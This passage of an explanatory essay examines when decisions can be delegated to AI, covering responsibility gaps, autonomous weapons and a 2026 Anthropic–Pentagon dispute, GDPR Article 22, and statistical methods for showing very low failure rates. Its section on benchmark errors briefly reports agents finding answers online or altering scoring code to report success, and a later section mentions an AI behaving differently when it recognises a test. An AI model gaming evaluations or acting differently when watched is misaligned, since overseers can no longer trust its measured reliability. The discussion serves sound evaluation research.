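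A machine that keeps learning while in use doesn't fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines an elevator that adapts to a building's traffic and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing a large financial loss. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay, and nobody in the building chose it, so nobody had enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias adds that a statistic such as "97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance" doesn't determine who is responsible.

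Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines and wanted morality and law to deal with the gap. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, argues for refusal in the case of war. In Sparrow's example, an AI-controlled aircraft knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a person did this, it would be a war crime. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame:

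- The programmers may have warned buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, and they can't control what it does after it has learned from experience.
- The commander accepted a risk by deploying it, as officers do when they order artillery fire. But the more the machine chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the commander for its choices.
- The machine would have to be capable of suffering before anyone could punish it.

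Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths in it. Accidents with no culprit happen in any war, but an army shouldn't use a weapon that typically leaves nobody to hold responsible.

Better reliability wouldn't make some delegations acceptable, as Sparrow shows with a comparison to child soldiers. A child assassin might kill a particular enemy more reliably than a bomb dropped from a great height, but sending the child would still leave a lethal decision to someone who can't be held responsible for it.

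The argument has limits. Sparrow treats a missile that merely finds its own way to a target like any other long-range weapon. Matthias's elevator also differs from many current AI systems, which don't learn in use. In a lawsuit over military use of its AI model Claude, Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that a deployed model doesn't change by itself. An operator can therefore test the same model it will use and so has more control than the elevator's owner had, though the model can still do things nobody predicted.

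### A judgment by a person

Other objections concern what people owe to those a decision affects. Sparrow thinks people have such obligations even to enemies in war. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing them, they are treated "like vermin", and their relatives can't learn who decided on the death and why.

Fourteen scholars made a stricter argument in a court brief supporting Anthropic (Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists, 2026). They argue that a just war requires a person to judge, for each violent act, whether the force is proportionate to the military goal and whether it spares civilians. They call these judgments "prudential—not mere pattern matching" and conclude that autonomous weapons could never meet the conditions for a just war. For anyone outside that tradition, the conclusion depends on the disputed premise that a human must make the judgment even if a machine would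 reach the same verdict.

European data protection law applies a milder version of this idea to everyday decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. When the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

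None of these exceptions depends on accuracy. A bank whose lending software was always right would have the same duties under Article 22 as one whose software was often wrong. But people can give up the protection by consenting, so Article 22 is much weaker than a complete ban on automated decisions.

### Powers that someone can take back

A weapon that always hit the right target could still give its owner too much power. In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, Amodei describes an army of 10 million drones commanded by one person or a small group. Human soldiers are expected to use common sense and can refuse an order. Amodei asks "who is holding the button and who can say no" when the army is made of drones.

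This objection gets stronger as the machines improve. Soldiers might disobey a government that ordered them to attack its own citizens, but perfectly reliable drones would carry out the order.

The objection doesn't require a person to make every decision. Small numbers of autonomous weapons might be acceptable if a legislature or court could withdraw them and the people in command couldn't prevent it. Economists also value keeping options open, but they would give up an option for a large enough gain, while someone who thinks certain powers must stay revocable would not.

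### Anthropic and the Pentagon

All three arguments came up in 2026, in a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War. The military was already using Claude under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department began asking in late 2025 to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

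In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", which select and engage targets with no human involved. He added that these weapons "may prove critical" for national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to help make the systems more reliable. In the CBS interview, he said the company was "not categorically against" such weapons.

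Anthropic's position on weapons was therefore "not yet", but better reliability would remove only some of its reasons for the two restrictions:

| Anthropic's reason | Would better reliability remove it? |
| --- | --- |
| An autonomous weapon could shoot civilians or friendly troops | Yes |
| It can't be relied on to show a trained soldier's judgment without proper oversight | Partly, though Anthropic also wants guardrails that don't exist yet |
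| A few people could control a huge force that nobody in it could refuse to serve | No |
| A surveillance system could collect more about Americans than its user intended | Yes |
| Mass surveillance of Americans is incompatible with democratic values | No |

The concern about concentrated power isn't permanent either, because new laws or a new chain of command could resolve it, though a lower error rate couldn't. The Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists note that their own opposition is stricter, because it would remain even if both the laws and the chain of command changed.

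The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier setting the limits. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. Three days later, Hegseth publicly demanded access to the models "for every LAWFUL purpose" and announced that the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

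The law permits many uses of autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that US military policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can meet that requirement by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that picks its own targets. The theologians would want a human to judge each attack. The department isn't publicly known to use any frontier AI model in an autonomous weapon.

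Two courts reached opposite results on the supply chain label, which Hegseth had imposed under two different laws. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern that "overly constrained AI models" could shut down and cause military operations to fail. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the majority's view that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks". Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal. Both cases concerned the government's treatment of a supplier, so they didn't settle when a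 machine may decide to kill.

Countries haven't settled that either. In November 2026 a United Nations weapons conference in Geneva failed to start negotiations on binding rules. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Governments agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal status.

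### The case against refusing

If people make more mistakes than the machine would, refusing to delegate has victims too, just as waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars would. Suppose soldiers in a campaign would wrongly kill 30 civilians and an autonomous system would wrongly kill 10. If the system were refused, 20 more civilians would die, and their families may not feel that the decision showed respect.

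Sparrow gives two reasons for insisting on responsibility anyway. The first is that respect for persons demands it regardless of the death totals, so anyone who relies on this reason has to accept the 20 deaths. The second is that courts couldn't prosecute war crimes if nobody were responsible for them, which would have disastrous effects on how armies fight. This second reason is a prediction, so a long record of machines killing fewer civilians would count against it.

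A partial answer is to let the AI block attacks but not start them. It could then prevent some of the 20 deaths, and a person would still decide on every attack that went ahead.

Another reply is that the law can make someone responsible. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do. This works well for compensation, because a company can pay for an injury that wasn't its fault. Matthias points out that societies already use taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault.

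Criminal punishment is harder to justify. Sparrow objects that an officer who takes the blame for a machine's choices may suffer for something they couldn't control. An officer who volunteered to take the blame has less to complain about, and would have a strong reason to reject a system they didn't trust. But that officer may still be unable to tell the relatives of someone killed why the machine selected that person.

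Critics also doubt that autonomous weapons are special. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to a later article by Sparrow, argues that using them shows no less respect for enemies than using weapons armies already accept. A soldier who fires a missile at a distant building may know nothing about the people inside. Sparrow's 2007 paper suggests the answer that someone still decided to attack that building. It condemns anti-personnel mines partly because nobody takes responsibility for whom they kill.

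The most practical objection is that requiring a human to sign off may add nothing. Sparrow gives the example of a fighter pilot whose AI labels nearby aircraft as friend or foe. The pilot makes the final decision but depends on those labels, and if a label is wrong, it isn't clear that the pilot is to blame. Sparrow also expects faster combat to push people out of the decision altogether.

Supporters of human decisions can answer that a signature counts only if the person has enough time, information and authority to say no. EU data protection regulators take a similar view of Article 22, under which a token human step doesn't stop a decision from being automated. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Taking this answer seriously means accepting slower decisions, which may be a severe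 disadvantage in combat. (How often human reviewers catch an AI's errors is a separate question.)

### Renewals and prison sentences

Few people would object in principle to an AI that renews prescriptions. Whether a drug is dangerous for a patient doesn't depend on who checks, and the patient mostly wants the check to be right. The clinic network can compensate anyone the AI harms. The AI never refuses a patient, because it sends doubtful requests to a doctor.

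Article 22 would probably still apply if the network were in the EU. Because the AI uses health data, the network would need either explicit consent or a law that allowed the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. It could ask for consent and offer a doctor's review to anyone who preferred one. If 5% of requests went to a doctor for this reason, the extra reviews would cost $60,000 a year. The network would also need enough trained reviewers to take the work back if it stopped using the AI.

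Many more people would object to an AI that sentenced criminals, even if it made fewer mistakes than judges. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a mistake. Developers could measure how often the AI agreed with experienced judges or how well it predicted reoffending, but neither measure shows that a sentence is just. People might agree on a better measure, so this difficulty alone doesn't justify refusing to delegate sentencing at any reliability.

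The objection in principle is that a criminal sentence is also a public condemnation. On this view, the state owes the defendant a hearing before someone who can understand a plea for mercy, give reasons and answer for the result. The state is also using force against the defendant, who, unlike a patient who chooses automated renewal, hasn't agreed to let a machine decide.

Refusing to delegate sentencing could still harm defendants. Suppose judges give clearly excessive sentences in 4% of 10,000 cases a year and an AI would do so in 1%. If judges keep the decision, 300 more people a year get excessive sentences. A court could reduce that number without handing over the decision by having the AI flag unusually harsh sentences for a second judge to review.

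In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score, but not to use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. This formally leaves the decision with a person, though a judge who always followed the score would contribute little to it.

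## Can a very low failure rate be shown before use?

Almost everyone needs to measure how often a machine fails before delegating a task to it, unless they would refuse to delegate the task even to a perfect machine. The measurement gets harder as the required failure rate falls. The clinic network could find out within weeks whether an AI misses fewer than 4% of hazardous requests, but nobody could test an aircraft computer for long enough to show that it fails less than once in a billion hours.

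### Counting tests without a failure

The best result a test can have is no failures. If an AI misses a share p of hazardous requests, and each request is an independent trial, its chance of getting through n of them without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p, the network needs enough requests that an AI at the limit would have only a 5% chance of a clean run:

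(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is small, this is close to 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. The limits from earlier sections need very different amounts of testing:

| Limit on the miss rate | Reason for the limit | Hazardous requests without a miss | Time for one network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.2% | Lowest expected cost | 70 | 4 weeks |
| 2% | Matches the human reviewers | 149 | 8 weeks |
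| 0.2% | One serious harm per decade | 1,497 | 18 months |
| 0.004% | One serious harm a year across 500 networks | About 75,000 | 75 years |

Only one request in 100 is hazardous, so testing the 0.2% limit takes about 150,000 ordinary requests. Running the AI alongside the reviewers on that many requests would cost $150,000. If all 500 networks pooled their results, they could test the 0.004% limit in about eight weeks.

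An AI that meets the 2% limit can easily fail a test that allows no misses. One that misses 1% of hazardous requests has only a 22% chance of passing, and one that misses 0.2% has a 74% chance. The network could decide in advance to allow one miss, but it would then need 236 hazardous requests instead of 149 to support the 2% limit.

After a miss, the developer may want to fix the fault and start counting again from zero. This discards the failure along with the earlier successes, so it is less cautious than it looks. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep the whole record and assume that the fix changed nothing. If the fixes did nothing, an AI that missed 2% of hazardous requests would still handle 149 in a row without a miss after about 965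 requests on average, or just under a year.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" means an AI worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean run. The phrase is also easily misread as a 95% chance that the AI is good enough. Suppose the network tests 100 AIs on 149 hazardous requests each, and that 10 of them never miss a hazardous request while the other 90 miss 2%. All 10 good AIs pass, along with four or five of the others, so about three in ten of the AIs that pass are bad.

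### A billion hours

By the rule of three, showing that a system fails no more than once per billion hours requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 34 years.

In 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for a requirement ten times as strict, one failure per billion ten-hour flights. If a system just met this requirement, testing 10,000 copies at once would take an average of 114 years to produce a single failure, and one failure would still be too few for a good estimate.

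Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes an average of 1.14 million years to produce a failure in a system that handles ten inputs a second in use, but 1.3 years in one that handles one a day. The renewal AI is closer to the second system, since a computer could run through years of requests in a few days. But someone also has to determine the right answer to each request, which they note often takes longer than running the test.

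Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993. They calculated that if software has run for some time without failing, and there is no other reason to trust it, it has an even chance of running for the same time again without failing. To have even odds of running for a billion hours without failing, the software must therefore already have done so for a billion hours.

Strong prior trust can make up for a short test, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on that trust. In one example, an engineer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that the software has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. The engineer must have put that chance at about 46% before the test.

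### Debugging records, good practice and proof

Besides the results of the latest test, developers know how often the software failed during development and how quickly failures became rarer as they fixed bugs. Statistical models can extrapolate this trend, and Littlewood and Strigini say the predictions are often accurate for modest levels of reliability.

Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Between the 40th and 130th failures of a command and control system, total testing time grew by a factor of nearly 12, but the estimated average time between failures grew by a factor of only about 3.7. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only more testing can show that it hasn't.

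Butler and Finelli extrapolated the debugging records of six experimental programs to the reliability needed for flight controls. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

A good development process is also weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a company has used the same method for n products and all of them met their reliability target. If nobody had any view of the method beforehand, the chance that the next product will also meet the target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next product still has a one in 12 chance of falling short. Even this estimate is probably too optimistic, because it treats the new product as similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. The estimate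 also assumes that the company knows the earlier products met their targets, which it usually can't know when the targets are very low failure rates.

Mathematical proof can establish that a design has some property, but the proof applies only to a formal description of the system and its surroundings. A proof that the renewal AI's software always refers patients with a recorded kidney problem would not help a patient whose clinic had entered the problem in the wrong field. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining proof, testing and good process supports somewhat stronger claims, but nowhere near one failure per billion hours.

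In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) concluded that the basic message of their 1993 paper was still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but the main doubt was now whether the simulation and the program that checked the results could be trusted. Verification tools had improved, but nobody was recording how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what failure rate anyone could infer from following the practices for a given safety integrity level.

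Requirements had meanwhile become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was allowed to fail once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for Sizewell B two decades earlier.

The failure rate a developer can show before use depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. A few lines of code in a reactor's protection system may support a much stronger claim than an air traffic control network can. People often cite Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper for a fixed limit beyond which no one can verify software, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, but the two deny having set one.

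They suggest two honest responses when the evidence falls short. Society can decline to use the system, or it can openly accept a weaker requirement, at least at first, as a political decision about risk. They criticise the response they saw in aviation's software standard, which was to demand a very low failure rate and then certify the software by a method that can't show the software achieves it.

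### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors need a disciplined way to include prior trust because it matters so much for rare failures. Bayesian statistics combines test results with a prior, which is a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates. But few people can justify a probability for every possible rate, so assessors often choose a mathematically convenient prior instead. If the test produces no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on that choice.

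Conservative Bayesian inference asks assessors only for the beliefs they can defend and assumes the worst about everything else. Zhao and colleagues apply it to self-driving cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, and a company wants to show that its cars do no worse. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The company states an engineering goal that is much stricter than the claim. Here the goal is to be 100 times safer than human drivers.
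2. Before any road testing, an assessor estimates the probability that the car meets this goal, such as 90%.
3. The assessor looks for the prior that fits this estimate but gives the claim the least support. If the test has no fatalities, this prior has only two possibilities. There is a 90% chance that the car only just meets its goal and a 10% chance that it is very slightly more dangerous than a human driver. A car that is only slightly too dangerous is the kind of bad car that a test is least likely to expose.
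4. The assessor updates these probabilities after n miles without a fatality.

If θ is the initial confidence, g the fatality rate at the goal and p the human rate, the final confidence in the claim is at least

θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs 69 million miles without a fatality to reach 95% confidence, while the classical formula requires 275 million. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence needs 476 million, so the conservative method can require more or less testing than the classical one.

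The same formula requires 273 million miles for someone who starts out 50% confident, and none for someone who starts out 95% confident. The result therefore still depends on prior belief, but the method puts that belief into a single number that others can challenge. The method can't support a claim stricter than the original goal, however long the test.

For the clinic network, suppose the claim is a miss rate below 0.2% and the goal is 0.002%. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the system meets the goal would need to see about 380 hazardous requests without a miss, and one who starts out 10% confident would need about 2,600. The classical figure was 1,497.

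The conservative method requires much more testing when failures occur. Zhao and colleagues consider a company that has recorded 43 fatalities in a long test and wants to show that its cars are 20% safer than human drivers. The classical method needs about 5 billion miles, while the conservative method needs 79 billion, even with 90% initial confidence.

Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculated how much extra testing caution requires in a more ordinary case, where an assessor wants to be 99% sure that software will handle its next 46 demands. Under a common prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely, the software must first handle 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor commits to only a few of that prior's probabilities and assumes the worst about the rest, the requirement rises to between 39,000 and 47,000 demands, which shows that most of the confidence came from the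 choice of prior.

### Where prior confidence could come from

Developers can't yet prove that a learned driving system is correct, so Zhao and colleagues rely mainly on the parts of the car that don't learn. A simple monitor that brings the car to a safe stop can use conventional software, which engineers know how to verify. (The clinic network's equivalent is the program that checks requests against fixed lists.) The assessor would base initial confidence in the monitor on the share of similar monitors, verified in a similar way, that later turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Simulated driving without a failure could raise that confidence.

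An AI that relies entirely on a language model has no such monitor, so its developer might point to earlier models instead. By the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule, 90% confidence requires eight similar predecessors that all met the goal. Showing that one of them missed less than 0.002% of hazardous requests would take about 150,000 such requests without a miss, or 15 million renewals. Few developers could have that record for one model, let alone eight. Starting from 10% confidence would be easier to defend, but the test would then be longer than the classical one.

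Assessors can also ask experts to turn varied evidence into a probability. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity*, Salako and Muhammad list such evidence as independent tests, checks of how the system handles unusual inputs, and experience with comparable systems. American nuclear risk assessments have used formal expert interviews where data were scarce. If experts give different answers, the assessor should repeat the calculation with each answer. In the renewal case, lowering the initial confidence from 90% to 80% roughly doubles the number of hazardous requests needed in the test, from 380 to about 790.

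Each of these calculations also treats the tests as independent, which they may not be. If most of the clinic network's hazardous requests involve the same two drugs, testing 1,497 of them gives little evidence about the other drugs. Salako and Muhammad examined what happens when an assessor has some doubt about independence. More failure-free tests raised the confidence the assessor could justify up to a point, then lowered it, because a very long run without failures could mean that the conditions had stayed easy.

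### Records that leave out the type of failure

Salako and Muhammad calculated how much difference it makes to record the type of each failure. Their example is a safety monitor in a self-driving car, which can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by missing a real danger. Some records show which type of failure occurred, while others show only that the monitor was wrong.

If the monitor has never failed, it makes no difference whether its record includes the type of error. But suppose it makes one error after about 900 billion correct decisions. To restore 95% confidence, the assessor would need about 10 billion more correct decisions if the record omits the type of error, but about 10 trillion, or 1,000 times as many, if the record includes it.

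Recording which kind of error a monitor made can make the assessor demand more evidence, because a good monitor might make one kind far less often than the other. An error of the rarer kind is then strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. If the assessor can't rule out that good monitors never make that kind of error, no amount of testing can restore the lost confidence. An assessor who sees only "one error" misses this possibility and accepts far too little evidence, despite using a method designed to be cautious.

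These are worst cases, and someone with better evidence about each type of error might need far fewer tests. If the record contains two errors of unknown type, the assessor can do the calculation for two false alarms, two missed dangers, and one of each, then use the least favourable result.

### Tests with wrong answers

A record can also be wrong about whether the system failed. Salako and Muhammad leave such mistakes out of their model, but they are common in tests of AI agents. In τ-bench, a widely used benchmark, agents handle requests from simulated customers. Rabanser and colleagues report that an earlier audit found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, including incorrect expected answers and ambiguous instructions. When they left those tasks out, the agents' accuracy rose significantly, so the faulty tasks had understated the agents' reliability. The agents also looked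 less overconfident, because the full benchmark had counted confidence in some correct answers as overconfidence.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, looked at how often leading agents passed the airline tasks on all five attempts. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had lowered this rate by nearly 50%.

A later version of the benchmark has had similar problems. In a case from *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a user asked an agent to cancel two flight reservations and add up the cost of the others. The agent cancelled the right ones and correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708. It failed the task because the answer key required 1628.

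The quality of benchmarks varies widely. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) used software to look for faults in 168 of them:

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Tasks with major problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aider Polyglot (programming) | 225 | 77 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 500 | 137 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 198 | 5 |
| τ²-bench, telecom tasks (customer service) | 114 | 0 |

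An automated audit can make mistakes too, so these counts are estimates. But even a few faulty tasks matter when the required failure rate is very low. If the test wrongly marked one correct decision in 1,000 as a miss, a perfect renewal AI would have only a 22% chance of completing 1,497 hazardous requests with no recorded misses.

Mistakes that hide failures are more dangerous. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that found the answers online or changed the scoring code to report success. In the renewal case, the human reviewers' decisions are the obvious answer key, but the reviewers miss 2% of hazardous requests. If the AI missed exactly the same ones, it would appear to have a miss rate of zero, and a longer test wouldn't reveal the problem. To support a claim of 0.2%, the network would need a better key, perhaps from several doctors who review each request separately and then follow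 up on the patients.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend reading the logs of an agent's actions as well as checking its score. Logs can reveal faulty tasks, cheating, and dangerous steps on the way to a correct result, which a passing score would hide.

### Which positions depend on the answer

This question matters most to those who want to set a maximum failure rate based on severity. Their method works for the clinic network's limit of 0.2%, which takes 18 months to test. It is hard to apply to limits as strict as aviation's, which are far too low for anyone to test in advance. Their best option then is to rely on a simple conventional safety system and require less reliability from the AI.

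If the standard is human performance, the difficulty of showing that an AI meets it depends on how good the people are. Showing that an AI matches reviewers who miss 2% takes a few weeks, while showing that it matches human drivers on fatalities takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Applying ALARP requires an estimate of how much harm each safeguard would prevent, which is easier to get for common failures than for rare disasters.

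Someone who compares expected costs can act on a best estimate, so a lack of statistical proof is less of an obstacle, but the estimate still needs evidence behind it. For the software fix that could take down a payment system, the break-even success rate was 99.9%. Supporting that rate at 95% confidence would take 2,995 fixes without a failure.

Medical regulators avoid part of the problem by grading the evidence instead of setting a failure rate, but patients then have no assurance about rare harms. Operators widen a system's autonomy in steps largely because this lets them collect evidence during use that would take too long to collect beforehand.

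The clinic network could find out whether the AI's failure rate is within a moderate limit by running a long enough trial of one fixed version on the network's own requests, with independent doctors checking the answers. For very low limits, the most useful evidence would be a public record of how AI systems performed over years of use after passing a given set of checks. If 100 similar systems had passed the same checks and all had then stayed within their limits, an assessor could start with about 99% confidence that the next one would too. If 20 of the 100 had exceeded their limits, that starting confidence would be only about 79%.

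## Does a measured failure rate last?

A trial can measure how often one version of the renewal AI missed hazardous requests last year, but the clinic network needs to know how often the AI will miss them next year, when the model, the patients and the surrounding software may all have changed. If the miss rate rises from 0.2% in the trial to 2% in use, the AI will miss 20 hazardous requests a year instead of two.

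### Sources of shift

Shift is any change in a system, its inputs or its surroundings that makes past measurements less informative. For the renewal AI, it could come from several directions:

- Model updates. The supplier replaces the model with one that is better on average but worse at reading scanned letters.
- New inputs. The network takes over a clinic whose patients are older and take more drugs.
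- Changed tools. A laboratory starts reporting kidney tests in different units.
- Changed instructions. Someone tells the AI to send fewer safe requests to doctors, and it sends fewer hazardous ones too.

A test can also mislead even if conditions stay the same afterwards. If the AI recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result, the measured rate never applied to real use.

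The miss rate can rise even if the AI does not change. Suppose the AI misses 0.1% of hazards that appear in a structured record and 1.1% of those that appear only in a doctor's notes. If a tenth of hazards appear only in notes, the overall miss rate is 0.2%. If that share grows to half, the miss rate triples to 0.6%.

### Reworded requests and broken tools

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, tested how some of these changes affect AI agents. They studied 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted tasks from two benchmarks: 165 from GAIA, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that had passed an earlier audit.

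The researchers ran every task five times, setting the models' randomness to zero where they could. They also had another model reword each task in five ways, made the agents' tools fail with 20% probability, and changed the names and data formats the tools used. After each task the agent rated its own confidence, and a language model checked the τ-bench conversations for broken rules.

From these runs the researchers calculated 12 measures in four groups:

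| Dimension | What it measures | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, steps and cost | Outcomes varied between runs for all the models |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives faults, new formats and rewordings | Most models coped well with faults and formats, but some did much worse after rewording |
| Predictability | Whether an agent's confidence matches its success | Recent models' average confidence was more accurate, but on GAIA they were no better at telling their successes from their failures |
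| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how badly | Recent models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds were the commonest violation |

The overall score averages the first three dimensions. The researchers kept safety separate because an average could hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of releases, the overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose much faster.

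The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds every time or fails every time scores 1, while one that succeeds in three runs out of five scores 0.04. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

If an agent consistently fails on the same kinds of task, its operator can learn to send those tasks to a person. The drawback is that the agent's overall failure rate depends heavily on how common those tasks are, so it can change a lot when the mix of tasks changes.

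The robustness results are encouraging for changed tools but less so for users who phrase things differently. The tests were too small to reveal much about rare failures. In 130 runs, five for each of 26 tasks, a rise in the failure rate from 0.2% to 2% would add only two or three failures. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only some of the changes agents encounter in practice.

The researchers list other limits. They used only two benchmarks, which cover a narrow range of agents' work, and one software set-up for each. The language model that judged safety can make mistakes, and other researchers might reasonably choose different measures. Setting randomness to zero may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The study also predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, so it may understate what the best current models can do.

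Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection that a capable enough model will also be reliable, but only for a model that never fails. The models they tested were far from that, so their reliability still had to be measured separately. The project's website, Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, reports that the same agent's scores can differ substantially between the two benchmarks. It recommends repeating tests at regular intervals to catch declines that would otherwise go unnoticed.

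### What an old record says about a new version

When a developer updates a system, the old version's record is still some evidence of how reliable the new version is, but it is hard to say how much. Zhao and colleagues extended their conservative Bayesian method to self-driving cars with two software versions.

The assessor wants to reach 95% confidence that the new version is at least as safe as human drivers, and starts with two beliefs. The first is 90% confidence that the old version meets a strict engineering goal of one-hundredth as many deaths per mile as human drivers. The second is some level of confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one.

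Let θ be the confidence in the old version and φ the confidence that the new one is no worse. The least favourable case that fits these beliefs has three possibilities:

- Both versions only just meet the goal, with probability θ + φ − 1.
- Both are very slightly more dangerous than human drivers, with probability 1 − θ.
- The old version is almost perfect but the new one is very slightly more dangerous than human drivers, with probability 1 − φ.

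After n miles in the old version and m in the new one, all without a fatality, the confidence in the new version is at least A / (A + B + C), where

A = (θ + φ − 1)(1 − g)ⁿ⁺ᵐ

B = (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ⁺ᵐ

C = (1 − φ)(1 − p)ᵐ

Here g is the target fatality rate and p is the rate for human drivers. Miles driven by the old version don't reduce C, because an almost perfect old version would have had a clean record no matter how bad its replacement was. Only miles driven by the replacement can count against that possibility.

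With 90% initial confidence, the old version needed 69 million miles without a fatality to reach the target. The table shows the position after an update at that point:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Confidence in its safety on the first day | Further miles needed without a fatality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 95% | None |
| 99% | 94% | About 19 million |
| 80% | 74% | About 170 million |

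A doubt of 1% therefore adds 19 million miles to the driving required. With 80% confidence, the new version needs more than twice as much driving as the old one did, because the assessor had a strong belief about the old version's safety but has only a comparison to support the new one's. An assessor who could defend 90% confidence in the new version directly could start again and would need only 69 million miles.

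An extremely long clean record can even weaken the case for the new version, because the old version is then more likely to have been almost perfect, which leaves more room for the new one to be worse. The same calculation applies when an unchanged car moves to another city, with φ as the confidence that the new roads are no more dangerous than the old ones.

For the renewal AI, the assessor with 90% initial confidence needed about 380 hazardous requests without a miss to support the 0.2% limit. By the same formula, an update would require about 100 more at 99% confidence, which would take the clinic network five weeks, or about 960 more at 80%, which would take just under a year. If the supplier replaced the model every six months, a network with 80% confidence would not finish testing one version before the next arrived.

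The network would also need grounds for its confidence. Under the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule, three similar updates that all turned out no worse would justify 80% confidence that the next one will be no worse, and 99% confidence would take 98 such updates. Few suppliers could show a record that long for any particular task.

### Plans for changes

In December 2022 the US Congress allowed the FDA to approve updates to a medical device in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its device, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they could bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan.

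A plan for the renewal AI might allow retraining every three months if each new version handled 1,497 hazardous requests without a miss, the number needed to support the 0.2% limit.

The plan would also have to limit how often the manufacturer can try. A version that misses exactly 0.2% has a 5% chance of passing. If the manufacturer tested 20 such versions on fresh requests, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed. If it reuses the same requests, developers may tune the AI to them without improving it on others.

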